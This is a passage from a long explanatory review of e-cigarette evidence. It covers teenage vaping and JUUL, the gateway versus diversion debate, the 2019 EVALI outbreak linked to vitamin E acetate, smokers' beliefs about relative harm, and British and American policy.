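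A better test would randomly give smokers either a voucher for ordinary vape shops or the same amount in cash. It would include smokers with no plans to quit, offer no counseling, and let people choose and change their devices. Researchers would follow everyone for at least two years, including those who never used the voucher, and use biochemical tests to check who was still smoking. They would report separately on complete switching, dual use and quitting nicotine altogether, so that readers could apply their own definition of success.

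The trial would have to be large. If 5 percent of the comparison group quit and vouchers raised this to 7 percent, researchers would need about 2,200 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If half of the vouchers went unused and the increase was only one percentage point, they would need more than 8,000 in each group. The two groups together would then include over half as many people as all 80 Cochrane trials combined.

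## JUUL, teenage vaping and whether it leads to smoking

Researchers cannot ethically assign e-cigarettes at random to teenagers who have never smoked, as they can to adult smokers. To find out whether vaping leads teenagers to smoke, they have to rely on surveys, studies that follow the same people for years, and the effects of laws. The question became much more urgent after 2017, when American high-school students took up a device called JUUL.

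### What was new about JUUL

Pax Labs, a San Francisco company, launched JUUL in June 2015. Its designers, Adam Bowen and James Monsees, had both smoked and wanted a substitute for cigarettes. The device looked like a USB stick and had no buttons or settings, so users just snapped in a sealed pod and inhaled. JUUL produced little visible vapor, so students could easily hide it.

JUUL's liquid probably mattered more than its shape. It contained about 59 milligrams of nicotine per milliliter, nearly three times the limit in England, and JUUL used nicotine salts to make this strength tolerable. The combination made JUUL a better replacement for cigarettes than most earlier devices, but also made it easier for someone who had never smoked to inhale an addictive dose.

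JUUL's launch campaign showed young-looking models against bright backgrounds and included parties, free samples and social media promotion. The pods came in flavors such as mango and mint. The company said it wanted only adult smokers as customers. Teenage use grew fastest two or three years after the launch, when young people were posting about JUUL themselves, so the first advertisements cannot fully explain the growth.

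In December 2018 Altria, which sells Marlboro in the United States, paid $12.8 billion for 35 percent of Juul Labs, the device's maker. The precautionary camp saw this as strong evidence that cigarette companies would profit from a new generation of nicotine users. But Altria later cut its estimate of the stake's value to about $250 million, and it gave up the stake in March 2023.

Juul Labs agreed in September 2022 to pay $438.5 million to more than 30 states that had investigated its marketing to young people. In April 2023 it agreed to pay another $462 million to six states and the District of Columbia. It also settled thousands of lawsuits from families, school districts and others. The company admitted no wrongdoing, so the settlements do not establish what it intended.

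### How many teenagers vape

The US government's National Youth Tobacco Survey asks students whether they have used each product in the past 30 days. These are its figures for high schools:

| Year | Vaped (percent) | Smoked cigarettes (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11.7 | 7.6 |
| 2018 | 20.8 | 8.1 |
| 2019 | 27.5 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 19.6 | 4.6 |
| 2021 | 11.3 | 1.9 |
| 2022 | 14.1 | 2.0 |
| 2023 | 10.0 | 1.9 |
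| 2024 | 7.8 | 1.7 |

The 2021 figures are hard to compare with the others because many students answered from home during the pandemic. In *Tobacco Product Use Among Middle and High School Students*, Jamal, Park-Lee and colleagues attributed most of the drop in high-school tobacco use between 2023 and 2024 to the fall in vaping.

In the latest survey, from 2025, 5.2 percent of middle- and high-school students vaped and 1.4 percent smoked, according to the FDA's *National Youth Tobacco Survey*. In 2019, 20 percent vaped, Science News reported in *Drop in vaping drives tobacco product use by U.S. youth*. Of the students who vaped in 2025, 41.2 percent did so on at least 20 days a month and two-thirds used disposable devices, according to *Tobacco product use among middle and high school students*. Those frequent users were about 2 percent of all students.

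Teenage vaping began before JUUL. The share of high-school students who vaped had already risen from 1.5 percent in 2011 to 16.0 percent in 2015, the year JUUL went on sale.

In Britain the rise came later and mostly involved cheap disposables. The share of 11- to 17-year-olds who currently vape rose from 3.2 percent in 2021 to 7.6 percent in 2023, and was 6.4 percent in 2026, according to ASH's *Use of vapes and other novel tobacco and nicotine products* (2026). About 19 percent had tried vaping, more than half of them only once or twice. Among smokers, 52 percent currently vaped, compared with about 1 percent of those who had never smoked.

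*Young people's perspectives on vape access and policy* notes that Britain banned disposable vapes in June 2025. The rate of current vaping was 7.2 percent that spring and 6.4 percent a year later, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Two explanations and how to test them

Teenagers who vape are more likely to smoke later. The gateway hypothesis is that vaping leads some of them to smoke when they otherwise would not have. They might become addicted to nicotine and look for more of it, or get used to holding, puffing and inhaling. The rival explanation, called common liability, is that the same traits and surroundings, such as a taste for risk or friends who smoke, lead teenagers to both products.

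A third possibility, diversion, is that vaping keeps some teenagers from smoking because it gives them an alternative. The three explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Vapers compared with otherwise identical nonvapers | Smoking if fewer teenagers can get vapes |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | More likely to smoke | Falls |
| Common liability | Equally likely to smoke | Stays the same |
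| Diversion | Less likely to smoke | Rises |

All three could be true of different teenagers. If vaping leads 10 teenagers to smoke and keeps 15 others from smoking, it reduces the number of smokers by 5, even though the gateway effect is real for the 10.

### What cohort studies found

In cohort studies, researchers survey teenagers who have never smoked, record who has vaped, and survey them again later to see who has started smoking. The best-known summary is *Association Between Initial Use of e-Cigarettes and Subsequent Cigarette Smoking Among Adolescents* (2017), by Soneji, Barrington-Trimis and colleagues. It covered nine studies with 17,389 participants aged 14 to 30. In the seven that tracked who started smoking, 23.2 percent of those who had tried e-cigarettes went on to try a cigarette, compared with 7.2 percent of the others. Samir Soneji also led the model that estimated a net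 loss of life from American vaping.

An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups, where the odds are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds ratio here was 3.83 before adjusting for other risk factors and 3.50 afterward, with a plausible range of 2.38 to 5.16. Khouja, Suddell and colleagues (2020), in *Is e-cigarette use in non-smoking young adults associated with later smoking?*, pooled 17 studies and found an odds ratio of 4.59, but did not think this clearly showed a gateway effect.

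These studies adjusted for different causes of smoking, and few covered all the obvious ones. *Is Adolescent E-Cigarette Use Associated With Subsequent Smoking?* (Sun, Mendez and Warner, 2021) adjusted for these causes in stages. David Mendez and Kenneth Warner had also built one of the models that found a net benefit from vaping. In the most recent data, from 11,560 American teenagers who had never smoked, 9.4 percent of those who had vaped smoked at least a puff in roughly the next year, compared with 1.9 percent of those who had not.

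| Factors adjusted for | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Age, sex, race, parents' education, income and grades | 4.07 |
| The above, plus exposure to other people's tobacco use | 2.28 |
| The above, plus openness to trying cigarettes | 1.92 |
| The above, plus use of alcohol, marijuana and other tobacco | 1.35 |

The last figure has a plausible range of 0.84 to 2.16, so the data are consistent with both no effect and a doubling of the odds. In three earlier rounds of the same survey, the odds ratio was still about 2.1 to 2.3 after full adjustment.

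Adjustment can also hide part of a real gateway effect. The survey asked about alcohol, marijuana and openness to smoking at the same time as it asked about vaping. If vaping had already made some teenagers more willing to try a cigarette, adjusting for that willingness would remove some of vaping's effect. But if the survey missed or poorly measured other causes of both vaping and smoking, even 1.35 could be too high.

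Other cohorts give mixed results. *Evidence that an intervention weakens the relationship between adolescent electronic cigarette use* reports that, in a study of 3,994 English pupils, adjustment reduced the odds ratio for ever smoking from 4.03 to 2.78, and for regular smoking from 3.60 to 1.27. In another British study, which had followed children since infancy, adjustment barely changed the odds ratio for ever smoking by age 17, from 5.31 to 5.25 (Begh, Conde and colleagues, 2025, *Electronic cigarettes and subsequent cigarette smoking in young people*).

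The link between vaping and smoking is often strongest among the teenagers who seem least likely to smoke. In one American study that Begh and colleagues reviewed, vaping was associated with 4.6 times the odds of later smoking among those with no intention to smoke, but only 1.6 times among those who intended to. This is some of the better evidence that vaping leads to smoking, since the traits that incline teenagers to do both should be weak in the first group. However, few teenagers in that group take up smoking, so a large ratio can still mean few extra smokers.

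Trying a cigarette is also much less harmful than smoking for years. Sun, Méndez and Warner (2023), in *Association of Electronic Cigarette Use by US Adolescents*, followed 8,671 teenagers to see who started smoking and was still smoking two years later. Vapers had higher odds of doing so, but few teenagers in either group did. The adjusted rates were 3.2 percent for current vapers and 1.3 percent for the others, and the data were also compatible with no difference.

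In the review by Begh and colleagues, only one of the 19 large analyses of ever having vaped found no association with starting to smoke. Cheng, Largo and Gogova, who worked for Altria when it still owned its stake in Juul Labs, reported that result in *E-cigarette use and onset of first cigarette smoking among adolescents* (2020). It resembles the most fully adjusted result from Sun and colleagues, but it should not count for much by itself.

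### Two reviews that disagree

In 2025 two teams reviewed this research and drew different conclusions. In *Vaping and harm in young people*, Golder, Hartwell and colleagues (2025) summarized earlier reviews, 21 of which covered starting to smoke. All 21 found an association with vaping, and most suggested that young vapers were about three times as likely to start smoking as non-vapers. Golder and colleagues wrote that this consistency supported a causal relationship, but that definitive evidence was lacking and they were recommending restrictions as a precaution.

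The 21 reviews are less independent than they look, because their 323 citations refer to only 90 different studies. The highest odds ratio, 26.01, was a mistake. Aladeokin and Haighton explained in *Corrigendum* that they had entered ordinary odds ratios as if they were logarithms. The correct figure is 3.86, in line with the rest.

Begh and colleagues agreed that young people who vape are more likely to smoke later. But they also included studies of whole populations, most of which compared smoking before and after e-cigarettes arrived or the law changed. Of 21 such studies on the availability of e-cigarettes, 12 found significantly less youth smoking where vapes were easier to get, or more where they were restricted. Two found the opposite. Begh and colleagues rated the certainty of all their findings as very low.

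The two reviews differ mainly in which studies they included and how they judged causation. Golder and colleagues relied mostly on cohort studies and gave great weight to the agreement among them. Begh and colleagues assessed how well each study ruled out other explanations, and judged every large cohort study to be at serious or critical risk of bias.

Begh and colleagues have the better argument about consistency. If risk-taking teenagers are more likely both to vape and to smoke, every cohort study that fails to measure risk-taking will find the same association. Kevin McConway, a statistician at the Open University, made this point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to umbrella review looking at youth vaping*. Stephen Burgess, a Cambridge statistician, thought a causal explanation plausible but said only a randomized trial could settle the matter. Glantz dismissed such objections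 as nitpicking in *The evidence for the ecig gateway to smoking keeps piling up* (2025).

Golder and colleagues also argued that their findings count against diversion, because diverted teenagers should be less likely to smoke than nonvapers. This is wrong unless the two groups were equally likely to smoke in the first place. Suppose 35 percent of the vapers in the 2017 summary would have tried a cigarette if vapes had not existed. Vaping would then have cut that share by about a third, to 23.2 percent, and vapers would still have been three times as likely as nonvapers to try a cigarette.

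### Teenage smoking as vaping rose

Supporters of e-cigarettes often point out that American teenagers smoked less as vaping spread. Between 2017 and 2019, vaping among high-school students more than doubled, while the share who smoked fell from 7.6 to 5.8 percent. That decline makes it very unlikely that vaping led large numbers of teenagers to become smokers.

The fall in teenage smoking does not rule out a smaller gateway effect, because taxes, smoke-free laws and changing attitudes were also reducing smoking. In the most recent data from Sun and colleagues, 11.3 percent of the teenagers had vaped at the start. At the next survey, 3.2 percent of those who had vaped had smoked in the past month, compared with 0.7 percent of those who had not. Even if vaping caused the entire difference, it would have added only about 0.3 percentage points to smoking in the whole group. An effect of that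 size would be almost impossible to detect in the overall trend, since high-school smoking fell by 3.5 points between 2018 and 2020.

Between 2019 and 2024, high-school vaping fell from 27.5 to 7.8 percent, and smoking fell from 5.8 to 1.7 percent. This is awkward for supporters of the view that vaping diverts teenagers from smoking. If vaping had been keeping large numbers of them from smoking, smoking should have risen as vaping fell, unless other causes were strong enough to prevent it.

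Researchers have also disagreed about whether the decline sped up. One American analysis in the review by Begh and colleagues found that smoking fell two to four times as fast after 2014, when vaping took off. Another found a drop of 0.75 percentage points a year before 2013, 1.64 points the next year, and 0.37 points a year from 2015 to 2019. The choice of years affects the result. Yearly falls in percentage points also tend to shrink as smoking becomes rare, so a smaller fall doesn't necessarily mean that progress slowed.

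In Britain, the share of 11- to 17-year-olds who had ever smoked rose from 14 percent in 2023 to 21 percent in 2025, after a rise in vaping. It fell to 18 percent in 2026, the same as in 2013. The initial rise in smoking fits a gateway effect, but neither a few years of survey data nor the American decline can settle whether one exists.

### Age limits, taxes and flavor bans

Laws give better evidence than national trends because states introduced them at different times. Researchers can compare the change in smoking in states that restricted vaping with the change in states that did not. Begh and colleagues report several such results from the United States:

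| Restriction on e-cigarettes | Age group | Change in smoking (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on sales to minors | 12 to 17 | +0.9 |
| Minimum purchase age | Adolescents | +3.1 |
| Ban on sales to minors | High-school seniors | −2.0 |
| Tax increase of $1 | Teenagers | +1.3 |
| Tax increase of $1 | 18 to 25 | +3.7 |

Most of these results support diversion. A later study estimated that age limits cut the share of young people who had ever vaped by about 25 percent but raised daily smoking by about 35 percent. Begh and colleagues judged the study with the negative result to be at critical risk of bias, and noticed that the better studies were more likely to find that restrictions increased smoking.

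One reason for caution is that many of the studies used the same few surveys, and most of the studies on age limits covered years before JUUL became popular. The economist Michael Pesko co-wrote both the review and at least half of the 12 studies that support diversion, though he took no part in appraising his own work. Estimates for similar laws also vary a lot.

There is less evidence on the effects of flavor bans. Abigail Friedman, a health economist at Yale, reported in 2021 that San Francisco's ban on flavored tobacco and vapes was associated with 2.24 times the odds of recent smoking among high-school students, relative to trends in other districts. Critics pointed out that the city's students had taken the survey in late 2018, before officials began enforcing the ban in January 2019. The study is therefore poor evidence of the ban's effect.

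A 2024 study by Friedman and two colleagues covered more places but looked at adults aged 18 to 29. State restrictions on flavored e-cigarettes were associated with a fall of 3.6 percentage points in daily vaping and a rise of 2.2 points in daily smoking. If the restrictions caused both changes, they would reduce overall harm, not counting addiction, only if vaping were more than about 61 percent as harmful as smoking. Teenagers may respond differently, because fewer have a smoking habit to return to.

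Begh and colleagues found one study of young vapers after a statewide flavor restriction, but the vapers' smoking varied over time with no clear direction. Golder and colleagues found only one review on flavors and smoking. It covered three studies and found no evidence that flavored liquids led to more smoking than unflavored ones.

### How to identify a cause

Another cohort study of the usual kind would add little. A better one would measure risk-taking, family smoking and mental health in childhood, before any participants had vaped, so that adjusting for these factors could not remove part of vaping's effect on later smoking. It would also follow participants into their twenties to distinguish those who only tried a few puffs of a cigarette from those who kept smoking.

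Researchers could also randomly assign schools to a program that discourages vaping without mentioning cigarettes. If the program reduced vaping and smoking fell too, that would support a gateway effect, while a rise in smoking would support diversion. The program would have to avoid changing students' attitudes to smoking, which might be difficult.

Such a trial would need to be enormous. Suppose the program cut the share of pupils who vape from 20 to 15 percent, and vaping raised a pupil's chance of smoking by 8 percentage points. The share of pupils who smoke would fall by only 0.4 percentage points. If 5 percent of the comparison group smoked, researchers would need about 45,000 pupils in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would need even more because pupils in the same school influence each other.

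Changes in the law affect far more people, so they are probably the most practical test. Begh and colleagues said that the only flaw in some existing studies of such changes was that the researchers had not published their plans in advance. In future, researchers could publish their plans before a tax or flavor ban takes effect, and check that surveys ask about vaping and smoking both before and after enforcement begins. These studies would measure the net effect on smoking, which is what a government needs to know, but they could not show how many teenagers smoked because of vaping or how many avoided smoking because of it.

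## The 2019 lung injury outbreak and what the public believes about vaping

In the summer of 2019, when teenage vaping in the United States was at its peak, healthy young people, all of whom had vaped, began arriving in hospitals struggling to breathe. By the following February, 68 people had died. The main cause was an additive in illicit cannabis vapes, but many Americans blamed nicotine e-cigarettes. The two camps still disagree about whether health officials were prudent or misleading, and about how much harm the public's mistaken beliefs have done.

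### From four teenagers to 2,807 patients

In the week of July 4, Lynn D'Andrea, a lung specialist at the Children's Hospital of Wisconsin, saw three teenagers with similar severe lung injuries. A fourth with matching symptoms had come in shortly before. Doctors took detailed histories and found that all four had vaped, according to KFF Health News' *Meet The Health Officials Who Alerted The World To The Alarming Vaping*. The state health department knew about the cases by July 10. After a press conference on July 25, a doctor in Illinois reported a possible case there.

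By early August Wisconsin had 11 cases, and its officials were still asking patients what they had vaped. "We strongly urge people to avoid vaping products and e-cigarettes," the state's health secretary said in WIAAP's *New Cases Identified in Investigation of Lung Disease*. Wisconsin alerted every other state on August 8. On August 17 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, announced 94 possible cases. Ten days later there were 215 in 25 states.

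*Severe Pulmonary Disease Associated with Electronic-Cigarette–Product Use* (Schier, Meiman and colleagues, 2019) sets out the case definition that the CDC published on August 30. A confirmed patient had vaped, or inhaled superheated cannabis concentrate, in the 90 days before falling ill. An X-ray or CT scan showed abnormal patches in the lungs, tests found no infection, and the medical record suggested no other plausible diagnosis. Patients with an infection could count as "probable" cases if their doctors thought it was not the only cause. Under this definition, nearly every patient was certain to be a vaper, but it did not matter what they had vaped.

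On September 6 the CDC advised people to consider not using e-cigarettes while it investigated the outbreak. It told people who kept vaping not to buy products off the street or add anything to them. Most patients had reported vaping THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis, but some reported vaping only nicotine, and investigators had found no product that all the patients had used.

Hospital admissions peaked at 215 in the week of September 15 (Krishnasamy, Hallowell and colleagues, *Characteristics of a Nationwide Outbreak of E-cigarette, or Vaping, Product Use–Associated*, 2020). By October officials were calling the illness "e-cigarette, or vaping, product use–associated lung injury", or EVALI (*Interim Guidance for Health Care Providers Evaluating and Caring for Patients*, 2019). In December the CDC removed 175 non-hospitalized patients from its count, leaving 2,291 patients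 and 48 deaths (American Hospital Association, 2019).

The CDC's *Outbreak of Lung Injury Associated with the Use of E-Cigarette, or Vaping* (2020) gives a final count of 2,807 hospitalized cases or deaths by February 18, 2020, including 68 deaths. The CDC then stopped collecting case reports from the states because cases had fallen sharply and it had identified the primary cause. Half of the patients in an earlier count were 24 or younger, but the median age of those who died was 49.5.

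### How investigators found the cause

Laboratories first tested the products. In September, New York's state laboratory reported that each of 34 patients who had used THC vapes had at least one product containing vitamin E acetate, an oily form of vitamin E common in supplements and skin creams. By December the laboratory had found it in 101 of 147 THC liquids from patients, according to *Analysis of Cannabinoid-Containing Fluids in Illicit Vaping Cartridges*. But many patients had used several products, so these tests could not show which one had injured them.

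The CDC therefore tested fluid washed from patients' lungs. *Evaluation of Bronchoalveolar Lavage Fluid from Patients in an Outbreak* (Blount, Karwowski and colleagues, 2019) gave the first results. All 29 samples contained vitamin E acetate, but the study had no healthy people for comparison.

On December 20, Blount, Karwowski and colleagues published a larger study, *Vitamin E Acetate in Bronchoalveolar-Lavage Fluid Associated with EVALI*. It compared 51 patients from 16 states with 99 healthy people. Of the healthy group, 52 used no tobacco or nicotine product, 18 only vaped nicotine and 29 only smoked.

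| Found in lung fluid | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin E acetate | 48 of 51 | 0 of 99 |
| THC or its breakdown products | 40 of 47 | 5 percent |
| Nicotine or its breakdown products | 30 of 47 | 52 percent |

The three patients without vitamin E acetate were all "probable" cases, and each had another diagnosis that could reasonably explain the injury. The laboratory also tested for plant oils, petroleum products and other additives, but found only coconut oil in one patient and limonene, a flavoring chemical, in another.

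Vitamin E acetate is about as thick as pure THC oil, so illicit sellers could dilute the oil cheaply without making it look watery. The additive made up half of the liquid, on average, in the patients' THC products where the FDA found it. Nicotine liquids are much thinner, so their makers have little reason to use it, and the FDA found none in 197 nicotine products from patients. The timing of the additive's appearance also fits the outbreak. In Minnesota, none of 10 products that police had seized in 2018 contained it, but all 20 THC products from September 2019 did.

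Blount and colleagues suggested that vitamin E acetate could injure the lungs by disrupting surfactant, the film that lets them expand and contract properly. They also suggested that heating it may produce ketene, an irritant gas.

The comparison group was limited because researchers had collected 90 of its 99 samples before 2019, when vitamin E acetate became a popular additive, and had not set out to recruit people who vaped THC. The study therefore could not show how many people inhaled the additive without falling ill. Another poison that accompanied the additive might have caused the injuries, but it would also have had to be in wide use across the country and to have appeared or sharply increased in THC products in 2019. The researchers knew of none that fit. The lack of a known alternative, together with the product tests, makes a very strong case that vitamin E acetate caused most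 of the injuries.

### Patients who reported only nicotine

The best argument for also blaming nicotine vapes came from the patients' accounts. Of the 2,022 patients who described what they had vaped, 82 percent reported using THC, but 274 (14 percent) reported using only nicotine. Krishnasamy and colleagues gave three possible explanations for the nicotine-only reports. Some patients may have hidden their THC use or not known what they were inhaling. Others may have had a different illness, since the CDC's case definition was deliberately broad. The rest may in fact have vaped only nicotine.

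The lung-fluid study supports the first explanation. Among 11 patients who said they had not vaped THC, 9 had it in their lung fluid. At least 8 of the 11 also had vitamin E acetate, since only 3 of all 51 patients had none. Smoking cannabis might explain the THC but not the vitamin E acetate. If 9 in 11 of the 274 patients were also wrong about THC, about 50 would remain who had not vaped it, or 2.5 percent of those with data. Eleven people are too few for a reliable estimate, but 14 percent is probably much too high.

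Officials had other reasons for caution. American emergency departments had seen a low but steady number of vaping-related visits for years before the outbreak. According to Glantz (2022), Laura Crotty Alexander, a lung specialist who studies e-cigarettes, said that nicotine vapes had caused some lung injuries before 2019 and still did. UCSF (2020) argued that nobody knew how many e-cigarettes contained vitamin E acetate, because manufacturers had so little oversight. In a letter published by the American Public Health Association (2021), health groups reported that children's hospitals were still seeing new cases every month, though some of those patients had used adulterated or street products.

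In August and early September, a broad warning was reasonable. People were dying, and if nicotine liquids had also been contaminated, a warning about THC alone would have left many vapers in danger. The case for a broad warning weakened as the test results came in.

The September guidance also made the serious mistake of not telling former smokers who vaped to avoid going back to cigarettes, which was an obvious risk of frightening them. The January 2020 guidance included that advice and limited the main warning to THC products. Reason Foundation's *Congress must hold CDC accountable for its vaping missteps* criticized the CDC for taking five months to drop the general warning. The CDC had been emphasizing THC before then, but it could have reassured former smokers much sooner.

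### The dispute over the name

Critics thought the CDC had directed suspicion at the wrong product from the beginning. Filter's *Vapes and Lung Disease* objected that the agency's first statement mentioned a link to e-cigarettes before saying that the cause was unknown. Filter's publisher has received grants from Juul Labs, but some prominent tobacco researchers made similar complaints.

In August 2021, 75 experts, including seven former presidents of the Society for Research on Nicotine and Tobacco, asked the CDC to stop using the name EVALI (e-cigarette or vaping product use-associated lung injury). They objected that in ordinary speech "e-cigarette" means a nicotine vape, and suggested "adulterated THC vaping associated lung injury" instead. The CDC refused that September, citing the 14 percent of patients who reported using only nicotine products and the remaining uncertainty, according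 to Filter's *Will the CDC Finally Abandon the Damaging Term "EVALI"?*. Michael Pesko, Kenneth Warner and five others repeated the complaint in the journal Addiction in December 2022, as Medical Xpress (2022) reported. Pesko has since written to the CDC's acting director, Jay Bhattacharya, to ask again.

Glantz called the CDC "correct and prudent" and pointed out that none of the 75 experts was a lung specialist. He also accused Pesko and the others of misrepresenting the lung-fluid study by leaving out its finding of nicotine in 64 percent of patients. This accusation was wrong, because they had correctly cited the study as showing that patients who denied using THC often had it in their lungs. The nicotine is weak evidence about the cause, since about half of the healthy people in the study had it too.

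The American Lung Association made a similar mistake when it responded to the first lung-fluid results. It wrote in its headline that all the patients' samples contained nicotine and THC, but reported in the text that 62 percent contained nicotine and 82 percent contained THC.

The outbreak's geography is also evidence against nicotine as the cause. Britain had millions of nicotine vapers but only two possible cases. Both patients died, and both had recently vaped synthetic cannabis, according to *Exposure to Negative News Stories About Vaping, and Harm Perceptions of Vaping*. Canada had 20 cases. The critics are right that EVALI is a poor name. A name that mentioned THC would have fit most cases better, and doctors could still have investigated any nicotine-only cases separately.

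Many people blamed the wrong product. In a poll that the 75 experts cited, two-thirds of respondents associated the deaths with "e-cigarettes such as JUUL", and 28 percent with cannabis vapes. *Media Reports and Knowledge of e-Cigarette or Vaping Use-Associated Lung Injury* covered 119,415 adolescents in California, of whom 55 percent blamed nicotine and 11 percent blamed marijuana. Among those who vaped only marijuana, just 7 percent blamed it, so the confusion was also dangerous for the people most at risk.

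### What smokers believe about relative harm

The share of Americans who thought vaping was less harmful than smoking was already falling before the outbreak. *Changing Perceptions of Harm of e-Cigarette vs Cigarette Use Among Adults* reports national surveys that asked whether e-cigarettes were less harmful than cigarettes, about as harmful, or more harmful. Between 2012 and 2017, the share of smokers who answered "less harmful" fell from 44.7 to 33.5 percent. The share who answered "about the same" rose from 11.0 to 33.9 percent, while the share who said they did not know fell from 43.5 to 27.1 percent. Many smokers who previously had no opinion seem to have come to believe, mistakenly, that vaping is about as harmful as smoking.

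Other American figures show a steeper fall, from 42 percent of all adults in 2013 to 16 percent in 2019 (East, Simonavičius and colleagues, 2025, *Interventions to change vaping harm perceptions and associations between harm perceptions*). Surveys can differ in their samples and questions, so the gap between the 2017 and 2019 figures does not measure the effect of the outbreak.

England has a better record because the Smoking Toolkit Study has asked a new sample of smokers the same question every month since November 2014. Respondents say whether they think e-cigarettes are less harmful to health than ordinary cigarettes, equally harmful or more harmful, or answer "don't know". *Trends in Harm Perceptions of E-Cigarettes vs Cigarettes Among Adults Who Smoke* (Jackson, Tattan-Birch et al., 2024) analyzed the answers of 28,393 adult smokers up to June 2023. *Changes in harm perceptions of e-cigarettes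 compared with cigarettes following the announcement* (Jackson, Brown et al., 2026) covered smokers aged 16 and over across Great Britain from January 2022 to June 2025, but gives its sample as 16,489 in one place and 14,295 in another.

| Date | Area | Less harmful (percent) | Equally harmful | More harmful | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | England | 44.4 | 30.3 | 10.8 | 14.5 |
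| January 2022 | Great Britain | 32.4 | 31.8 | 16.9 | 19.6 |
| June 2023 | England | 26.7 | 33.7 | 23.3 | 16.4 |
| January 2024 | Great Britain | 21.0 | 36.9 | 28.5 | 14.5 |
| June 2025 | Great Britain | 18.7 | 37.5 | 31.3 | 12.5 |

The outbreak's effect is clear in the English data. The share of respondents answering "less harmful" had declined slowly to 33.2 percent by July 2019, then dropped to 25.1 percent in early 2020. It returned to its earlier level by the end of 2020. Interviewers switched from home visits to telephone calls in April 2020, which may explain some of the recovery, although comparisons of the two methods found similar results.

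EVALI therefore explains only a small part of the long decline in Britons' belief that e-cigarettes are less harmful than cigarettes. More of the decline happened before 2019 and after 2021, when disposable vapes became popular with teenagers and the news covered them heavily. In June 2023, 19.0 percent of English smokers who did not vape thought e-cigarettes were less harmful, compared with 41.6 percent of those who did vape.

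The survey question doesn't distinguish people who think vaping is slightly less harmful from those who accept the 95 percent figure. But more than two-thirds of British smokers now answer "equally harmful" or "more harmful", both of which contradict the evidence. Some other national surveys find more smokers with accurate beliefs, perhaps because those surveys are conducted online.

### Whether mistaken beliefs cost lives

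Supporters of e-cigarettes say these beliefs kill people by keeping them smoking. That can be true only if the beliefs affect behavior. They may just reflect it, as when smokers who have already decided to switch persuade themselves that vaping is safer.

Studies that ask about beliefs first and behavior later help show whether beliefs affect behavior. East and colleagues reviewed 39 of them. In 13 of 16 studies, adults who thought vaping was less harmful than smoking were more likely to start vaping, vape more or switch. Five of six studies linked beliefs about relative harm to later smoking, including relapse among people who thought vaping was at least as harmful as smoking. *Perceived relative harm of electronic cigarettes over time*, a British survey, found that believing vaping was less harmful predicted later vaping even among people who had never tried an e-cigarette, after adjusting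 for whether they smoked. Most of this research had a high risk of bias, and none of it can fully rule out that people who are more willing to switch also hold more accurate beliefs.

The effect on deaths depends on how strongly beliefs influence switching, which nobody has measured well. Suppose that among 100,000 smokers, 26,000 fewer know that vaping is less harmful than smoking, roughly the fall in the Toolkit figures. If knowing this raised a smoker's chance of switching in a year from 3 to 5 percent, 520 fewer would switch each year, but if the belief had no effect of its own, the number would not change.

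Filter also cited research linking the 2019 scare to lower vape sales and higher cigarette consumption in the United States. Supporters of e-cigarettes would expect this, but local governments were restricting vape sales at the same time, so smokers may have been responding to vapes being harder to buy as well as to fear.

Experiments avoid some of these problems by randomly assigning what people see. In *Effects of brief exposure to misinformation about e-cigarette harms on twitter*, American and British smokers who read tweets saying that e-cigarettes are as harmful as smoking, or more harmful, became less willing to buy them. This shows only that reading such messages can change people's intentions shortly afterward.

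Messages also seem able to correct mistaken beliefs, at least briefly. In 10 of the 16 adult studies of relative harm, beliefs shifted toward what the messages said, whether or not it was accurate. But 38 of the 46 studies of messages in the review by East and colleagues measured beliefs only immediately before and after people saw the message. *Tackling Smoker Misperceptions About E-cigarettes Using Expert Videos* warns that corrections rarely work completely and can reinforce the original mistake. There is good reason to give smokers accurate information, but little direct evidence yet on how many would quit because of it.

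### Teenagers hear the same messages

The precautionary camp replies that nobody can tell smokers that vaping is safer without telling teenagers too. The review by East and colleagues gives this reply some support, since in 8 of 9 studies young people who saw less harm in vaping were more likely to start or to vape more. Anyone who uses this kind of evidence to argue that fear keeps smokers from switching should also accept that fear keeps some teenagers from vaping. In the Twitter experiment, American smokers who read that e-cigarettes were completely harmless became more willing to buy them, and such exaggeration could plausibly attract teenagers too.

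Both youth studies that checked found that warnings about vaping made teenagers more likely to believe, wrongly, that it was as harmful as smoking. General warnings had the same effect on adults in 5 of 8 studies. Some youth programs taught this directly. An American campaign, Rethink Vape, told young people that vaping was no less harmful than smoking, and a video game for 10- to 13-year-olds taught that it was equally harmful or worse.

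British officials have tried to address both smokers and nonsmokers with the message "if you smoke, vaping is much safer; if you don't smoke, don't vape." They repeated it around January 2024, when the government announced its ban on disposable vapes. The share of smokers answering that vaping is "less harmful" had been shrinking by about 20 percent a year, and afterward it shrank by about 8 percent a year. The message may have helped, but the share also had less room to fall because so few smokers still held this accurate belief.

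A warning that exaggerates the risk of vaping might also make teenagers who already vape more willing to smoke, since they would think smoking was no more harmful. East and colleagues found only two studies that tested whether young people's beliefs about relative harm affected their smoking, and neither found a link.

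## Why British and American health authorities disagreed

American health agencies were much slower than British ones to tell smokers that vaping is safer than smoking, although both had mostly the same research. Britain was the more unusual of the two. A 2019 review, *What are the respiratory effects of e-cigarettes?*, placed it at one extreme for promoting vaping as harm reduction and noted that medical societies generally favored caution, with the Royal College of Physicians a notable exception. A European Respiratory Society panel had concluded that no evidence showed e-cigarettes to be safer than other tobacco products. That conclusion was already hard to defend, because Goniewicz and colleagues had found the year before that vapers had lower levels of toxicants than smokers.

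### What British officials told smokers

The British position is older than the e-cigarette market. Sharon Green, Ronald Bayer and Amy Fairchild, public health researchers at Columbia University, traced the position's history in *Evidence, Policy, and E-Cigarettes* (2016). In 2007 the Royal College of Physicians argued that "nicotine itself is not especially hazardous" and that an acceptable substitute for cigarettes could save millions of lives.

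McNeill and colleagues advised in their 2015 review for Public Health England that smokers who had failed to quit by other methods could be encouraged to try e-cigarettes. Public Health England added that there was no evidence so far that vaping was leading children or nonsmokers to smoke. It also saw vaping as a cheap way to narrow the health gap between rich and poor, since poorer people smoke more.

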